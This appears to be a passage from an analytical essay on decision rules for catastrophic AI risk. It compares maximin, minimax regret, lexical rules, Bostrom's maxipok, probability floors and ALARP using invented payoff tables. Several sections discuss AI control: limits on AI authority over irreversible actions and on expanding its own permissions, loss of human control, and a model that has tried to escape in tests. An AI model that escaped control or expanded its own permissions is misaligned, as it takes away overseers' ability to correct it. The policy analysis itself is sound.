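Both principles apply to a permanent loss of control over AI. But if Lifland is right that developers would learn little from a short delay, the case for acting now depends mostly on the catastrophic harm principle.

### Maximin and Gardiner's conditions

The simplest rule for choosing without probabilities is maximin, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It requires only a ranking of outcomes from best to worst.

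Maximin gives absurd advice if it is used for every decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares an option worth either 7 or 6 with one worth either 15 or 5. Maximin picks the first because its worst outcome is better by 1. But if each option had a 99% chance of its better outcome, the first would be worth 6.99 on average and the second 14.9.

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulatory policy in general but describes four situations in which it is attractive. In two of them, the worst cases are bad enough, given their probability, that ordinary cost-benefit analysis could also justify eliminating them, so maximin adds little. One of the other two involves fat tails. The other involves Knightian uncertainty, where people can list the possible outcomes but can't assign probabilities to them. Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty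 in the regulatory context*, argues that Knightian uncertainty exists, which economists often deny, and that AI may be an example.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner worked out when maximin is reasonable in *A core precautionary principle* (2006), drawing on John Rawls's theory of justice. Gardiner's conditions are:

1. Nobody can know the probabilities of the outcomes, or any estimates are extremely insecure.
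2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The threats are realistic.

Home insurance is an everyday case because owners rarely know the chance of a fire, would save only the premium by going uninsured, and couldn't accept losing the house.

None of the four conditions mentions irreversibility, so permanence matters only if it helps make an outcome unacceptable. It had a larger role in Rawls's original argument, in which people choosing the principles of their society can't revise the choice later. *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change* (Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter, 2024) lists this among the reasons maximin is rational for that choice.

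### Does frontier AI meet the conditions?

The condition on probabilities fits some AI risks much better than others. Analysts have a long record of ransomware attacks, but none of people losing control of an advanced AI. *Dark Speculation* (2025) argues that frontier AI also involves "radical uncertainty", in which people can't conceive of all the relevant events. This is a problem for both maximin and expected value, because nobody can compare worst outcomes that nobody has thought of. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) similarly describes decision theory as dealing with "known unknowns".

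The condition on gains is the most disputed. Developers expect AI to cure diseases and greatly increase wealth, and a patient with a fatal illness cares a lot about gains above a guaranteed minimum. In Growiec and Prettner's model, such gains can even outweigh the risk of extinction. The economist Jonathan Aldred instead interprets the condition as covering outcomes so bad that no gain could compensate for them. A permanent catastrophe might meet that test however large the benefits of AI are, but only for someone who already accepts that avoiding it should take absolute priority.

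The condition is easier to meet when the decision is narrower. Someone deciding whether to stop AI development altogether has to consider every cure it might bring, but hosting a model instead of publishing its weights gives up much less, since patients can benefit from a hosted model too. Maximin is therefore more plausible as a rule about publishing weights than as a rule about AI as a whole.

Extinction and permanent loss of control count as unacceptable. But the precaution must also guarantee an acceptable outcome, which one developer usually can't do alone. If it stops and its competitors continue, the worst possible outcome may be unchanged, and maximin then gives it no reason to stop. Steigleder and colleagues raise a similar objection about climate policy, which has no single decision-maker and no well-defined pair of options. An enforceable treaty between the main AI powers would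 come closer to guaranteeing an acceptable outcome.

METR's reviewers saw limited abilities in Anthropic's July models, which is a reason to doubt that the realism condition held for those models and a weaker reason to doubt that it holds for their successors.

Even where all four conditions hold, maximin may add little to what other decision rules already recommend. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Daniel Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions make the decision so easy that many rules which usually disagree would recommend the same thing. The conditions give little guidance when precautions are expensive, as they are with AI. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) also disputes whether Gardiner's rule matches people's intuitions about the standard environmental cases.

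### Minimax regret

Maximin ignores the benefits an option gives up. Minimax regret counts them. The regret of an option, in a given state of the world, is the difference between its outcome and the best outcome available in that state. The rule selects the option whose largest regret is smallest. In this invented example, the numbers stand for overall benefit:

| Option | Outcome if model is safe | Outcome if model is dangerous | Regret if safe | Regret if dangerous | Largest regret |
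|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 100 | −1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Host with safeguards | 70 | −75 | 30 | 75 | 75 |
| Withhold | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Maximin recommends withholding the model, because the outcome can then be no worse than 0, whereas minimax regret recommends hosting it, because withholding a safe model would forgo 100 units of benefit. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) notes that people sometimes confuse the two rules, which agree only in special cases.

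If hosting a dangerous model would do more than 100 units of harm, minimax regret also recommends withholding it. A permanent catastrophe would probably exceed any such limit, but the developer has to estimate the size of the harm to check. To apply maximin, the developer only needs to know that the catastrophe is the worst outcome. This makes minimax regret harder to use for losses that people can't quantify.

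The recommendation also depends on which options are listed. Without the option of publishing the weights, the best outcome from a safe model is 70. The largest regret is then 70 for withholding and still 75 for hosting, so the recommendation switches to withholding. A developer that wanted permission to host its model could get it by adding a reckless option that nobody intended to choose.

Defenders of precaution disagree about whether maximin or minimax regret expresses it better. Sven Ove Hansson describes a dying lake that a chemical might save, though the chemical would harm animals that drink the water. The lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, so using the chemical yields −5 if it works and −17 if the lake dies anyway. Maximin recommends leaving the lake alone, since the worst outcome is then −12. Minimax regret compares each outcome with what the better choice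 would have yielded, and it recommends the chemical because the largest shortfall is 5, against 7 for doing nothing. Hansson considers maximin the precautionary rule because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case. Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits.

For frontier AI, minimax regret seems the fairer rule when the possible harm is large but repairable, because the benefits are also large. It is less convincing for permanent catastrophe, because the result then depends on an invented number. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* leaves the choice of method open and asks which approaches can handle trade-offs when uncertainty is high and many effects are hard to quantify.

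### When precaution forbids every option

Sunstein's best-known criticism of strong precaution is that precautions carry risks of their own. If a government must prevent any activity that might cause a catastrophe, it must block the release of a powerful AI model. But it must also allow the release, because the model might help prevent a pandemic. Steel calls the wider problem the dilemma objection, since critics think weak precaution is trivially true and strong precaution contradicts itself.

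A common reply is to set a minimum level of evidence before the rule applies. Steel points out that this doesn't help if the evidence for the precaution's own risks also reaches that level. Another reply, from Per Sandin, is that a precaution is always against a particular danger. On this view, doctors who give antibiotics before surgery are taking a precaution against infection, and the spread of resistant bacteria is a separate matter. Steel rejects this too, because nobody has a good reason to ignore a serious side effect when deciding whether to take a precaution.

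Steel's own answer is proportionality, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the version of the rule used to justify a precaution must not also be grounds for rejecting it. Efficiency means choosing the least costly of the consistent precautions. Steel also rejects decision rules that let scientific uncertainty block action indefinitely.

The rule "if an activity could possibly cause a catastrophe, ban it" fails the consistency test because it would ban AI models but also prohibit the ban, which could possibly cause a catastrophe too. A regulator could instead use the rule "if experts have identified a credible way for an activity to cause a catastrophe, require safeguards against it". If a model can coach someone through making a pathogen, this rule would justify filters on dangerous biological questions. It is consistent unless experts can also identify a credible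 way for the filters to cause a catastrophe. If a narrow filter and a complete block on biology both pass the consistency test, the narrow filter is more efficient because it burdens researchers less.

Proportionality is a good answer to the charge that precaution always contradicts itself, but its results depend on what counts as a catastrophe. In a review of *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Manson objects that Steel counts climate change as a catastrophe, but not a carbon tax costing 1% to 3.5% of world output, without giving a standard for comparing them. The same problem arises with AI. If a catastrophe is anything that kills thousands of people, a long delay to a model that would have sped up medical research may count as one, and a rule requiring that delay would be inconsistent. The same rule may be consistent if only extinction counts. Manson also notes that Steel uses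 "irreversible" for damage that takes a long time to recover from, without specifying how long.

Manson also worries about double-counting, because Steel wants caution in how scientists assess evidence, in which decision rules governments adopt, and in how regulators apply them. An AI developer could similarly assume that a model has crossed a threshold, assume the worst about its safeguards, and then apply maximin. Each step may be defensible, but together they could block a model whose actual risk is small.

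### Evidence about probability

Maximin also discards useful evidence. In the payoff table, hosting has a higher expected value than withholding if the chance that the model is dangerous is below about 48%, and a higher expected value than publication if that chance is above about 3%. A regulator who can say only that the chance is between 5% and 20% therefore has enough information to choose hosting. A regulator following maximin would ignore that range and withhold the model.

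Gardiner replies that maximin applies only when probabilities are unknown or extremely insecure. This condition rules out the clearest mistakes, but it doesn't settle the many cases where estimates span a wide range, because a wide range is still evidence. It would be odd to treat Righetti's very wide range for deaths from AI-assisted bioterrorism as either a precise forecast or no knowledge at all.

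Some philosophers apply precaution to evidence and would give more weight to signs of danger than to signs of safety. John Harris and Søren Holm object that this distorts people's beliefs over time and could do more harm than good. Stephen John responds by proposing two standards, one for scientists seeking the truth and a more cautious one for regulators trying to prevent harm. AI developers could do the same by publishing an unbiased estimate alongside the more cautious figure they use for decisions. Reviewers could then see how much caution each step had added.

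A precautionary rule may still depend on the probability estimates it was meant to avoid. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) discusses a rule that requires low-cost measures to reduce suffering in any AI with a significant probability of being sentient. Researchers disagree about what counts as a sign of consciousness and whether such signs apply to AI at all, so they may be unable to tell whether a system's probability of sentience is significant. A rule for dangerous capabilities has the same weakness if it applies only above some probability of catastrophe.

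### Describing the worst case

Maximin compares options only by their worst outcomes, so whoever describes those outcomes can change the recommendation. Suppose someone adds a third possibility to the payoff table, in which a rival's model causes a disaster that the developer's own model would have stopped if hosted. If withholding the model has a payoff of −2,000 in that case, and hosting has no payoff worse than −75, the maximin recommendation switches from withholding to hosting. It switches even if the new possibility is a thousand times less likely than the others.

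If the worst case is described too vaguely, it can be the same for every option. "Human extinction", for example, is possible whether or not a developer releases its model, because an asteroid could cause it. The rule then can't distinguish between the options unless the developer asks which extinction scenarios each would cause or prevent.

Precautionary rules are usually limited to realistic threats. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster observes that scholars of precaution agree on this even though they disagree about almost everything else. David Resnik suggests judging whether a threat is plausible by criteria such as coherence, explanatory power and analogy with known cases. He also separates plausibility from probability, so a threat could be plausible even if people thought it almost impossible. Resnik's criteria would exclude invented disasters with no mechanism. They are less decisive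 for AI takeover, since experts who accept them can still disagree about whether the analogies are good.

### AI safety as control over irreversible actions

A proposal from May 2026 applies precaution to what an AI system is allowed to do and requires no estimate of how likely the system is to cause a catastrophe. Shu and Wei (2026), in *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility*, define safety as keeping irreversible power out of the hands of any single highly efficient decision-maker, instead of proving that AI is always correct. They propose three limits:

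1. AI has no authority to carry out irreversible decisions, such as using military force or releasing code that spreads by itself.
2. AI has no direct control over critical resources, including weapons, energy systems and large computing clusters.
3. AI can't expand its own permissions or abilities faster than a fixed rate unless outsiders approve.

Shu and Wei measure a decision-maker's power, which they call control mass, by multiplying the number of decisions it makes, their average impact, how widely they take effect, and the share that take effect without anyone outside substantively reversing them. Their main theorem is that if the three limits always hold, every AI system has less control mass than the most powerful human institution.

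They demonstrate only that if AI has no authority over irreversible decisions, humans keep that authority, which follows almost directly from the first limit. The claim about total control mass does not follow. Suppose a ministry makes 10 irreversible decisions a day, each with an impact of 100 and a reach of 10. Its control mass is 10,000. An AI that ranks news stories makes a million reversible decisions a day, each with an impact of 1 and a reach of 1, and a tenth of them take effect without review. Its control mass is 100,000, although it has broken none of the limits. The third limit also restricts only the speed of self-expansion, so an AI that expanded slowly could still become very powerful.

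Shu and Wei also show that small risks add up over many actions, but this again follows from the arithmetic of repeated exposure and provides no evidence about the real risk per action. Their proof that responsibility becomes harder to trace as AI makes more decisions assumes that traceability falls as the number of decision paths rises. They acknowledge that researchers still need to calibrate the model with evidence from particular industries.

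The theorem does not show that the limits would make irreversible harm less likely. A hurried official might approve whatever the AI recommends, a danger Shu and Wei recognise. A chatbot with no authority could still teach someone to make a weapon.

As a design rule, the first limit is more persuasive than the theorem. It treats irreversibility separately from severity, which none of the companies' tests for accepting risk do. It also agrees with Nagaraj and Lee's finding that review and repair are no substitute for removing an AI agent's ability to do irreversible damage. But someone still has to decide which actions are irreversible, and this requires estimates because Shu and Wei include any decision with a large expected cost of reversal.

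Shutting down critical infrastructure has been given as an example of an irreversible decision, but some shutdowns can be reversed. At a city waterworks, a defensive AI might be able to switch off the pumps before an attacker wrecked them, and engineers could restart them the same day. If the AI had to wait ten minutes for an operator's approval, the city could permanently lose its aquifer.

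## Rules that put unrecoverable harm first

Someone who thinks unrecoverable catastrophe matters more than anything else can still use probabilities, which maximin ignores. A lexical rule ranks options by their chance of unrecoverable catastrophe and considers other consequences only to break ties. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter of a word matters only if the first letters are the same.

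Suppose a developer has three options (the numbers are invented):

| Option | Chance of unrecoverable catastrophe | Other benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | 0.5% | 100 |
| Host with safeguards | 0.05% | 80 |
| Withhold | 0.04% | 0 |

Withholding the model carries some risk because other developers' models remain in use. A developer following the lexical rule withholds it, giving up 80 units of benefit to reduce the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point. The developer would do the same for a reduction of one in a trillion, or if the benefit were 80 million units. The rule does at least rank the three options, whereas treating catastrophe as infinitely bad would not.

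### The continuity axiom

Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, includes an axiom called continuity. Stefánsson states it in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* for three outcomes, where A is better than B and B is better than C. For some probability p strictly between 0 and 1, the decision-maker must be indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.

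Let B be the world as it is, A the same world with one more disease cured, and C human extinction. A gamble gives A with probability p and C otherwise. Under a lexical rule, B beats the gamble for every p below 1, so no p makes the two equal. A finite penalty for extinction can't reproduce this, however large it is, because some risks will always be small enough to accept. If A is worth 1, B is worth 0 and C is worth −M, the gamble is worth taking once the chance of extinction is below 1/(1 + M).

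A common defence of continuity is that people already accept small risks of death for small gains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) observes that many people say they would never risk their lives for $10, yet would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Stefánsson accepts that people take such risks but denies that this makes it irrational to refuse them.

Another argument for continuity is harder to resist. It starts with a long list of outcomes from worst to best, each only slightly better than the one before. A planner would presumably accept a small chance of dropping one step in return for a good chance of rising one step. The planner would presumably still accept if the possible drop were one step worse but also less likely. Repeating this trade down the list leads to a gamble that risks extinction for a slight improvement, which a lexical rule forbids.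 To avoid this, the planner has to refuse the trade at some step, and so treat two nearly equal outcomes completely differently.

Recovery from a disaster is uncertain, so harms don't divide neatly into recoverable and unrecoverable. A war that leaves civilisation with a 90% chance of recovering carries a 10% chance of permanent loss, and even a severe flood may slightly raise the chance of a later collapse. A lexical rule, which puts avoiding unrecoverable harm ahead of every other goal, must cover these small chances too if applied consistently, so it can't be limited to a few obvious catastrophes.

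Stefánsson also explores a weaker condition, under which a planner may risk catastrophe only for a large enough improvement. In one example with ten ranked outcomes, the worst is catastrophic and the improvement must be at least seven steps. The planner could risk catastrophe to move from the third-worst outcome to the best, but not from the fifth-worst to the best. This seems closer to what people believe than a strict lexical rule, since a society facing a terrible future may have reason to gamble even though a comfortable one does not.

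### Why ties hardly ever happen

Under a lexical rule, ordinary benefits matter only when two options carry exactly the same risk of catastrophe. Almost anything a developer does could change that risk slightly, including whom it hires and how it spends its money, so ordinary benefits would almost never count.

The estimates aren't accurate enough for this kind of comparison either. If the figures for hosting and withholding could each be wrong by a factor of ten, nobody knows which option is safer, yet the rule bases the whole decision on that comparison.

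The developer could treat risks within 0.01 percentage points of each other as tied. But suppose its options have risks that rise from 0.04% to 0.5% in steps of 0.01 points, each with slightly larger benefits than the last. Every option ties with the next, so the developer chooses the next one for its benefits, and after 46 steps it has accepted a risk more than twelve times the original. It can prevent this only by comparing each option with the safest one instead of the previous one.

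### Bostrom's maxipok

The best-known rule of this kind is maxipok, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed for people trying to do good impartially. They should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. An existential catastrophe is either the premature extinction of intelligent life that originated on Earth or the permanent, drastic destruction of its potential. Stefánsson points out that maxipok violates continuity, though Bostrom offered it only as a rule of thumb.

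Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) argues that Maxipok can be a harmful guide even for people who care mainly about the far future. In its example, governments can remove a 1% risk of extinction from bioterrorism by forming a strong world government, but doing so would permanently make civilisation 5% less valuable. If a surviving civilisation is otherwise worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the world government and 95 with it. Under Maxipok, governments should still form it, because doing so lowers the risk of extinction.

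The 5% loss in this example is also permanent, but it doesn't count under maxipok because it isn't drastic. So a lexical rule gives priority only to irreversible harms bad enough to enter its first category, and treats other permanent losses like ordinary harms.

Maxipok would work well if nearly all possible futures were either very good or close to worthless, because the only way to improve the future would then be to make the good kind more likely. Forethought considers several arguments for this picture, such as the idea that any decent society would eventually discover what is morally best and pursue it, and finds them inadequate. For example, a permanent dictator could create almost any kind of society, and might learn what is good without caring about it.

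A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, replies that a heuristic can't be "false" and should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with other rules. That is a fair defence of Bostrom's original proposal, but it doesn't help developers or regulators who want a fixed rule, because they would need to know in advance when to set the heuristic aside.

The philosopher David Thorstad questions how much a reduction in existential risk is worth. Suppose the risk of extinction is 20% in every century. The expected future is then four centuries long, and eliminating the risk for this century alone adds only one more. According to *Summary: High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad argues that the value of reducing the risk becomes overwhelming only if humanity is in a short period of high risk that will give way to lasting safety. He examines three arguments for this assumption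 and finds them unconvincing.

Bostrom's own recent work shows how much the priority depends on who counts. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers only the interests of people now alive. They have about 40 years left on average, and Bostrom assumes that safe superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400. Launching it immediately then increases their life expectancy if

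(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be about 33%. Bostrom also models waiting for safety to improve, and usually finds that a delay of no more than a few years is best.

In this calculation, extinction is no worse than the early deaths of everyone alive, because people who would never be born are given no weight. The calculation therefore leaves out most of what makes extinction a permanent loss. Bostrom leaves the view that counts future generations for later work. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reply defending the paper describes the paper's perspective as one possible part of a more complex view, not as the correct one. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom nevertheless calls the case for acceleration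 "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

### Safety first and caps on ruin

In 1952 the economist A. D. Roy proposed a "safety-first" rule, under which investors choose the portfolio with the smallest chance of leaving them below a disaster level, d. An investor who knows only the average outcome, μ, and its standard deviation, σ, can't calculate that chance. But as long as μ is above d, the chance can't exceed σ²/(μ − d)², so Roy's investor chooses the portfolio that minimizes this upper limit.

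Suppose disaster means ending up with less than 60. A portfolio with an average of 110 and a standard deviation of 20 has at most a 16% chance of disaster. One with an average of 130 and a standard deviation of 35 has at most a 25% chance, so the investor picks the first despite its lower average. Ordinary gains still matter, because a higher average moves the investor further from disaster.

The rule transfers poorly to AI. A model's medical benefits don't make it less likely to escape its developer's control, and the formula doesn't work for losses so fat-tailed that they have no finite standard deviation.

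Other economists, including Lester Telser, instead capped the chance of disaster and maximised the average return among the options that met the cap. With a cap of 0.1%, the AI developer can't publish the weights but can still host the model or withhold it, and the better choice depends on how large a loss it assigns to a catastrophe. If it values a catastrophe at −10,000, hosting is worth 80 − 5 = 75 and withholding is worth −4, so it hosts the model. If it values a catastrophe at −1,000,000, hosting is worth −420 and withholding is worth −400, so it withholds the model.

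A cap keeps tiny differences in risk from deciding every choice, but they still matter near the limit. It forbids an option with a risk of 0.101%, whatever its benefits, but allows one with a risk of 0.099%. A cap also fails if no option meets it. If the limit were 0.03%, even withholding would be too risky, and the developer would need a second rule, such as choosing the option with the lowest risk.

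### Probability floors and how to evade them

A probability floor works in the opposite direction, because the decision-maker disregards any risk below it. US regulators, for example, have often used a one-in-a-million lifetime cancer risk as a cutoff. Adding a floor to a lexical rule deals with the problem of tiny differences. With a floor of 0.1%, hosting and withholding both count as free of catastrophic risk, and the developer hosts because of the benefits. But with a floor of 1%, all three options would count as safe, and the developer would publish the weights.

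Someone can evade a probability floor by describing one risk as many. If a model has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, an assessor could divide that into 10,000 scenarios, each with a probability of one in a million. If the floor is one in 100,000, every scenario falls below it and the assessor reports no risk. A developer can also evade the floor by dividing one large release into many small updates, each with a risk below it.

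*Against the de minimis principle* argues that a floor will either lead people to ignore risks they shouldn't, such as the certain death of one person, or be impossible for ordinary people to apply. Suppose a machine will kill one randomly chosen person out of 10 million. Each person's risk is below a one-in-a-million floor, but someone will certainly die. To avoid ignoring that death, the decision-maker has to add up the risks before applying the floor. This requires deciding which risks to group together, across people, scenarios and years, and having enough information to add them all.

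Smith, in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*, defends a de minimis rule that disregards abnormal possibilities instead of improbable ones. Smith counts an event as abnormal if it would need special explanation. A win by any particular lottery ticket is improbable but not abnormal, because some ticket has to win. Splitting a risk into smaller scenarios lowers the probability of each without making it more abnormal, so splitting is a much less effective way to evade this rule than one based on probability.

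However, this approach may be poorly suited to unprecedented risks. An AI takeover would need a great deal of explanation, if only because it has never happened, so a regulator might wrongly dismiss it as abnormal. A regulator could reasonably reply that an escape would be much less surprising if the model had already tried to escape in tests.

### Sharing a cap

A cap has a related problem, because many developers can each stay below it while their combined risk is far above what society would accept. If society accepts a total risk P from n independent releases, each release can have a risk of at most

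1 − (1 − P)^(1/n),

which is roughly P/n when P is small. Suppose society accepts a 1% chance of unrecoverable catastrophe over a decade, and five developers each make 20 releases. Each release may then carry a risk of about 0.01%. If every release were instead allowed the full 1%, the total would be about 63%.

An equal split may not be best. A release that could cure a common disease might deserve a larger share than an upgrade to a chatbot, and a company that enters the market late still needs a share. Somebody has to make these decisions for the whole industry, and a developer writing its own framework can't.

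Total risk is harder to control when developers measure their own risk against competitors' models. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* calls this a "boiling frog" dynamic. Meta's framework, which Stelling and colleagues quote, bases its thresholds on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. If two models could each enable the same attack, either developer could argue that its model doesn't uniquely enable it.

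### Tolerability limits and ALARP

Safety engineers have long combined caps on risk with weighing the costs and benefits of safeguards. In the UK nuclear industry, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is "unacceptable", and one below one in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between these limits, operators must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). They can stop adding safeguards only when the cost of more would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

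ALARP sets a higher standard than ordinary cost-benefit analysis. If a safeguard costs £30 million and prevents £10 million of expected harm, it fails a simple cost-benefit test. Under ALARP, the operator would probably still have to buy it if the regulator considered a cost of three times the benefit proportionate. Unlike a lexical rule, ALARP gives safety extra weight that is large but finite.

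In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) apply these ideas to safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. They observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing existential catastrophe, the severity "would appear to be infinite". They suggest that ALARP eases the problem, because whoever is responsible for the risk may deploy the model once reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate.

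ALARP doesn't solve the problem if the severity of extinction is infinite. A safeguard that reduced the chance of extinction by one in a trillion would prevent an infinite expected loss, so no cost could be disproportionate. The developer would have to keep adding safeguards forever, much as under a lexical rule. To use ALARP, the developer has to give extinction a finite value or agree on a probability at which it can stop.

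Feakins and colleagues say that regulators, users and developers all need to decide how much of the remaining risk they will tolerate, but they also describe a "risk owner" who makes the final choice. That owner may be able to compensate the victims of an industrial accident, but nobody could compensate anyone after human extinction, so it is hard to justify leaving the choice to one company.

Existing limits can't simply be copied either. Under a limit on individual risk, 8 billion simultaneous deaths count the same as 8 billion unrelated ones, so the limit doesn't account for the permanent loss of everything that would have come afterwards. If regulators limited each person's risk of death from AI to one in 10,000 a year, a technology with a one-in-10,000 annual chance of killing everyone would meet the limit, even though the chance of extinction over a century would be about 1%.

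The total risk that a limit allows depends on its unit. In US aviation, failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. A fleet that flew 50 million hours a year could have one such failure every 20 years and still meet this standard. The equivalent unit for AI isn't obvious. A limit per model would allow more total risk as companies released more models, and a limit per user would allow more as models gained users.

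### Numerical limits for AI

*Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, a 2024 paper by Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung, proposed limits on risk itself. For example, a model might be barred from raising the chance of a certain amount of economic damage by more than a set number of percentage points. They considered such limits more principled than capability thresholds but harder to apply, because risk estimates were unreliable. They therefore recommended that companies use risk limits to help set capability thresholds, then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. They thought regulators should ultimately set the risk limits.

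Two years later, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* found that companies still mostly used capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk. It argues that this makes safeguards harder to justify, because the thresholds aren't directly tied to particular harms and their likelihood. It also found that companies often leave out safety margins. In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration, rather than the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents.

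The review found even less on how to judge a model's risks together. Some established methods follow a principle called "globally at least equivalent", which lets a reduction in one risk compensate for an increase in another. A company could then offset a higher chance of catastrophe by preventing enough fraud. The review leaves open whether one unacceptable risk should make the whole model unacceptable. An unacceptable risk of unrecoverable catastrophe should, because no reduction in fraud would help people recover from it.

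*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a workshop paper from September 2026, adds that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify a real concern about biological weapons but don't define how much help is too much. The paper discusses a proposal by Krystal Jackson and colleagues to calculate the probability that an AI-enabled cyber threat crosses a set limit, which could trigger a pause or an audit. Their method uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and effects with a probability for each link.

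These networks can include defences as well as attacks, but they quickly become unwieldy. An event with ten possible causes, each present or absent, needs probabilities for 1,024 combinations. Standard networks also can't represent feedback, such as attackers changing tactics after defenders improve.

An estimate can also leave out scenarios nobody has thought of. If the known scenarios add up to 0.08% and the cap is 0.1%, the missed scenarios could easily use up the remaining 0.02 percentage points without the developer knowing. To reduce this problem, *Dark Speculation* proposes that one group invent detailed catastrophes while another independently estimates their probability and damage, as insurers do.

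Another approach in the workshop paper combines firm guarantees against a few categorically unacceptable events with probabilistic assessment of other risks. It resembles the treaties that ban chemical and biological weapons outright instead of managing their use. Of these proposals, it is the closest to a lexical rule, but some events are much easier to guarantee against than others. An engineer can guarantee that a model isn't connected to a weapons system by never building the connection. Feakins and colleagues doubt that mathematical proofs of safety can work for systems as complex as general-purpose models, so developers probably can't guarantee that a model will never help anyone design a weapon.

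### Are company halts lexical?

OpenAI's commitment to halt development at the Critical level is closer to a cap on the probability of catastrophe than to a lexical rule, with capability used as a proxy for probability. It resembles a lexical rule in that it doesn't mention benefits, but it applies only once a model reaches the Critical level, and it ends once OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. Below that level, OpenAI doesn't have to choose the option with the lowest chance of catastrophe.

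Competitors' conduct can weaken such a cap, because OpenAI's safeguards and Anthropic's promises to delay both depend partly on what competitors do. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* describes some companies' thresholds as "tripwires" for stopping and others as ladders that lead to stricter safeguards. Meta's thresholds are tripwires, but whether Meta stops still depends on what other models can do, because the test is whether its model "uniquely" enables an attack.

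A lexical rule would not always require an unconditional halt. Suppose a careful developer's halt would let a reckless competitor build the most powerful model first, raising the world's chance of permanent catastrophe from 2% to 3%. The lexical rule would require the careful developer to continue, because the rule compares the total chance of catastrophe under each option, whereas a strict ban on dangerous development would require the developer to stop. Anthropic used a version of the argument for continuing when it dropped its commitment to pause, and outsiders can't easily check the estimates behind such an argument.

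## How each rule changes the ranking of AI risks

Suppose a regulator can eliminate only one of five AI risks this year. The numbers below are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units. Each probability is the chance that the harm starts this year.

| Risk | Annual probability | Harm per year | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack on infrastructure | 10% | 100 | 1 year |
| AI-assisted pandemic | 1% | 5,000 | 1 year |
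| Mass manipulation | 20% | 20 | 30 years |
| Permanent loss of human control | 0.1% | 1,000 | For ever |
| Misuse of released model weights | 8% | 200 | 10 years |

The regulator's risk matrix has four probability bands, divided at 0.5%, 5% and 15%, and four severity bands, divided at 50, 500 and 3,000 units of first-year harm. The regulator numbers the bands on each scale from 1 to 4 and multiplies a risk's two band numbers to get its score. The expected-value scores count either first-year harm alone or discounted harm over the whole duration.

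| Rule | Cyberattack | Pandemic | Manipulation | Loss of control | Released weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix score | 6 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Expected loss, first year only | 10 | 50 | 4 | 1 | 16 |
| Expected loss, full duration at 2% | 10 | 49.5 | 90 | 50 | 145 |
| Expected loss, full duration at 0.5% | 10 | 50 | 111 | 200 | 156 |
| Maximin: total harm if it happens, at 2% | 99 | 4,950 | 451 | 50,000 | 1,813 |
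| Lexical rule: rank | 5th | 4th | 3rd | 1st | 2nd |
| Probability floor of 0.5%: rank | 4th | 3rd | 2nd | Disregarded | 1st |

The last two rows use full-duration expected loss at 2% to order the risks that the rule itself doesn't place.

### How the rules disagree

The risks are the same in each of these rows, but the regulator's choice of which one to eliminate depends on how much future harm it counts. Under the matrix and the first-year score, the regulator eliminates the pandemic and ranks loss of control last. If it counts every year of harm at a 2% discount rate, it eliminates the released weights instead, and the pandemic drops to fourth. At 0.5%, it eliminates loss of control.

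The regulator might try to fix the matrix by basing the severity band on total harm instead of first-year harm. The released weights would then score 9, the pandemic and manipulation 8, the cyberattack 6 and loss of control 4. Loss of control would still rank last, although its total harm is ten times the pandemic's, because both are in the top severity band. No risk in the lowest probability band can score above 4.

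Maximin compares options, so it needs the regulator's five possible choices. If at most one of the risks will happen, eliminating loss of control leaves the pandemic as the worst possible outcome, and every other choice leaves loss of control. The regulator therefore eliminates loss of control. Minimax regret gives the same answer here, because the regret from leaving a risk in place is simply the harm it does. But both rules switch to the pandemic if the regulator counts only the first year, when the pandemic does five times as much harm. (Under Gardiner's conditions, nobody should use maximin in this example, since the probabilities are known.)

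The lexical rule puts loss of control first because it is the only risk whose harm is certain to be unrecoverable. A cap of 0.01% a year on the chance of unrecoverable harm would also single out loss of control, but would not rank the other four risks. Both results depend on the assumption that people always recover from those four. If more than one in ten AI-assisted pandemics led to a permanent collapse, pandemics would be more likely than loss of control to cause unrecoverable harm and would rank first. Mass manipulation would match loss of control if one case in 200 were unrecoverable.

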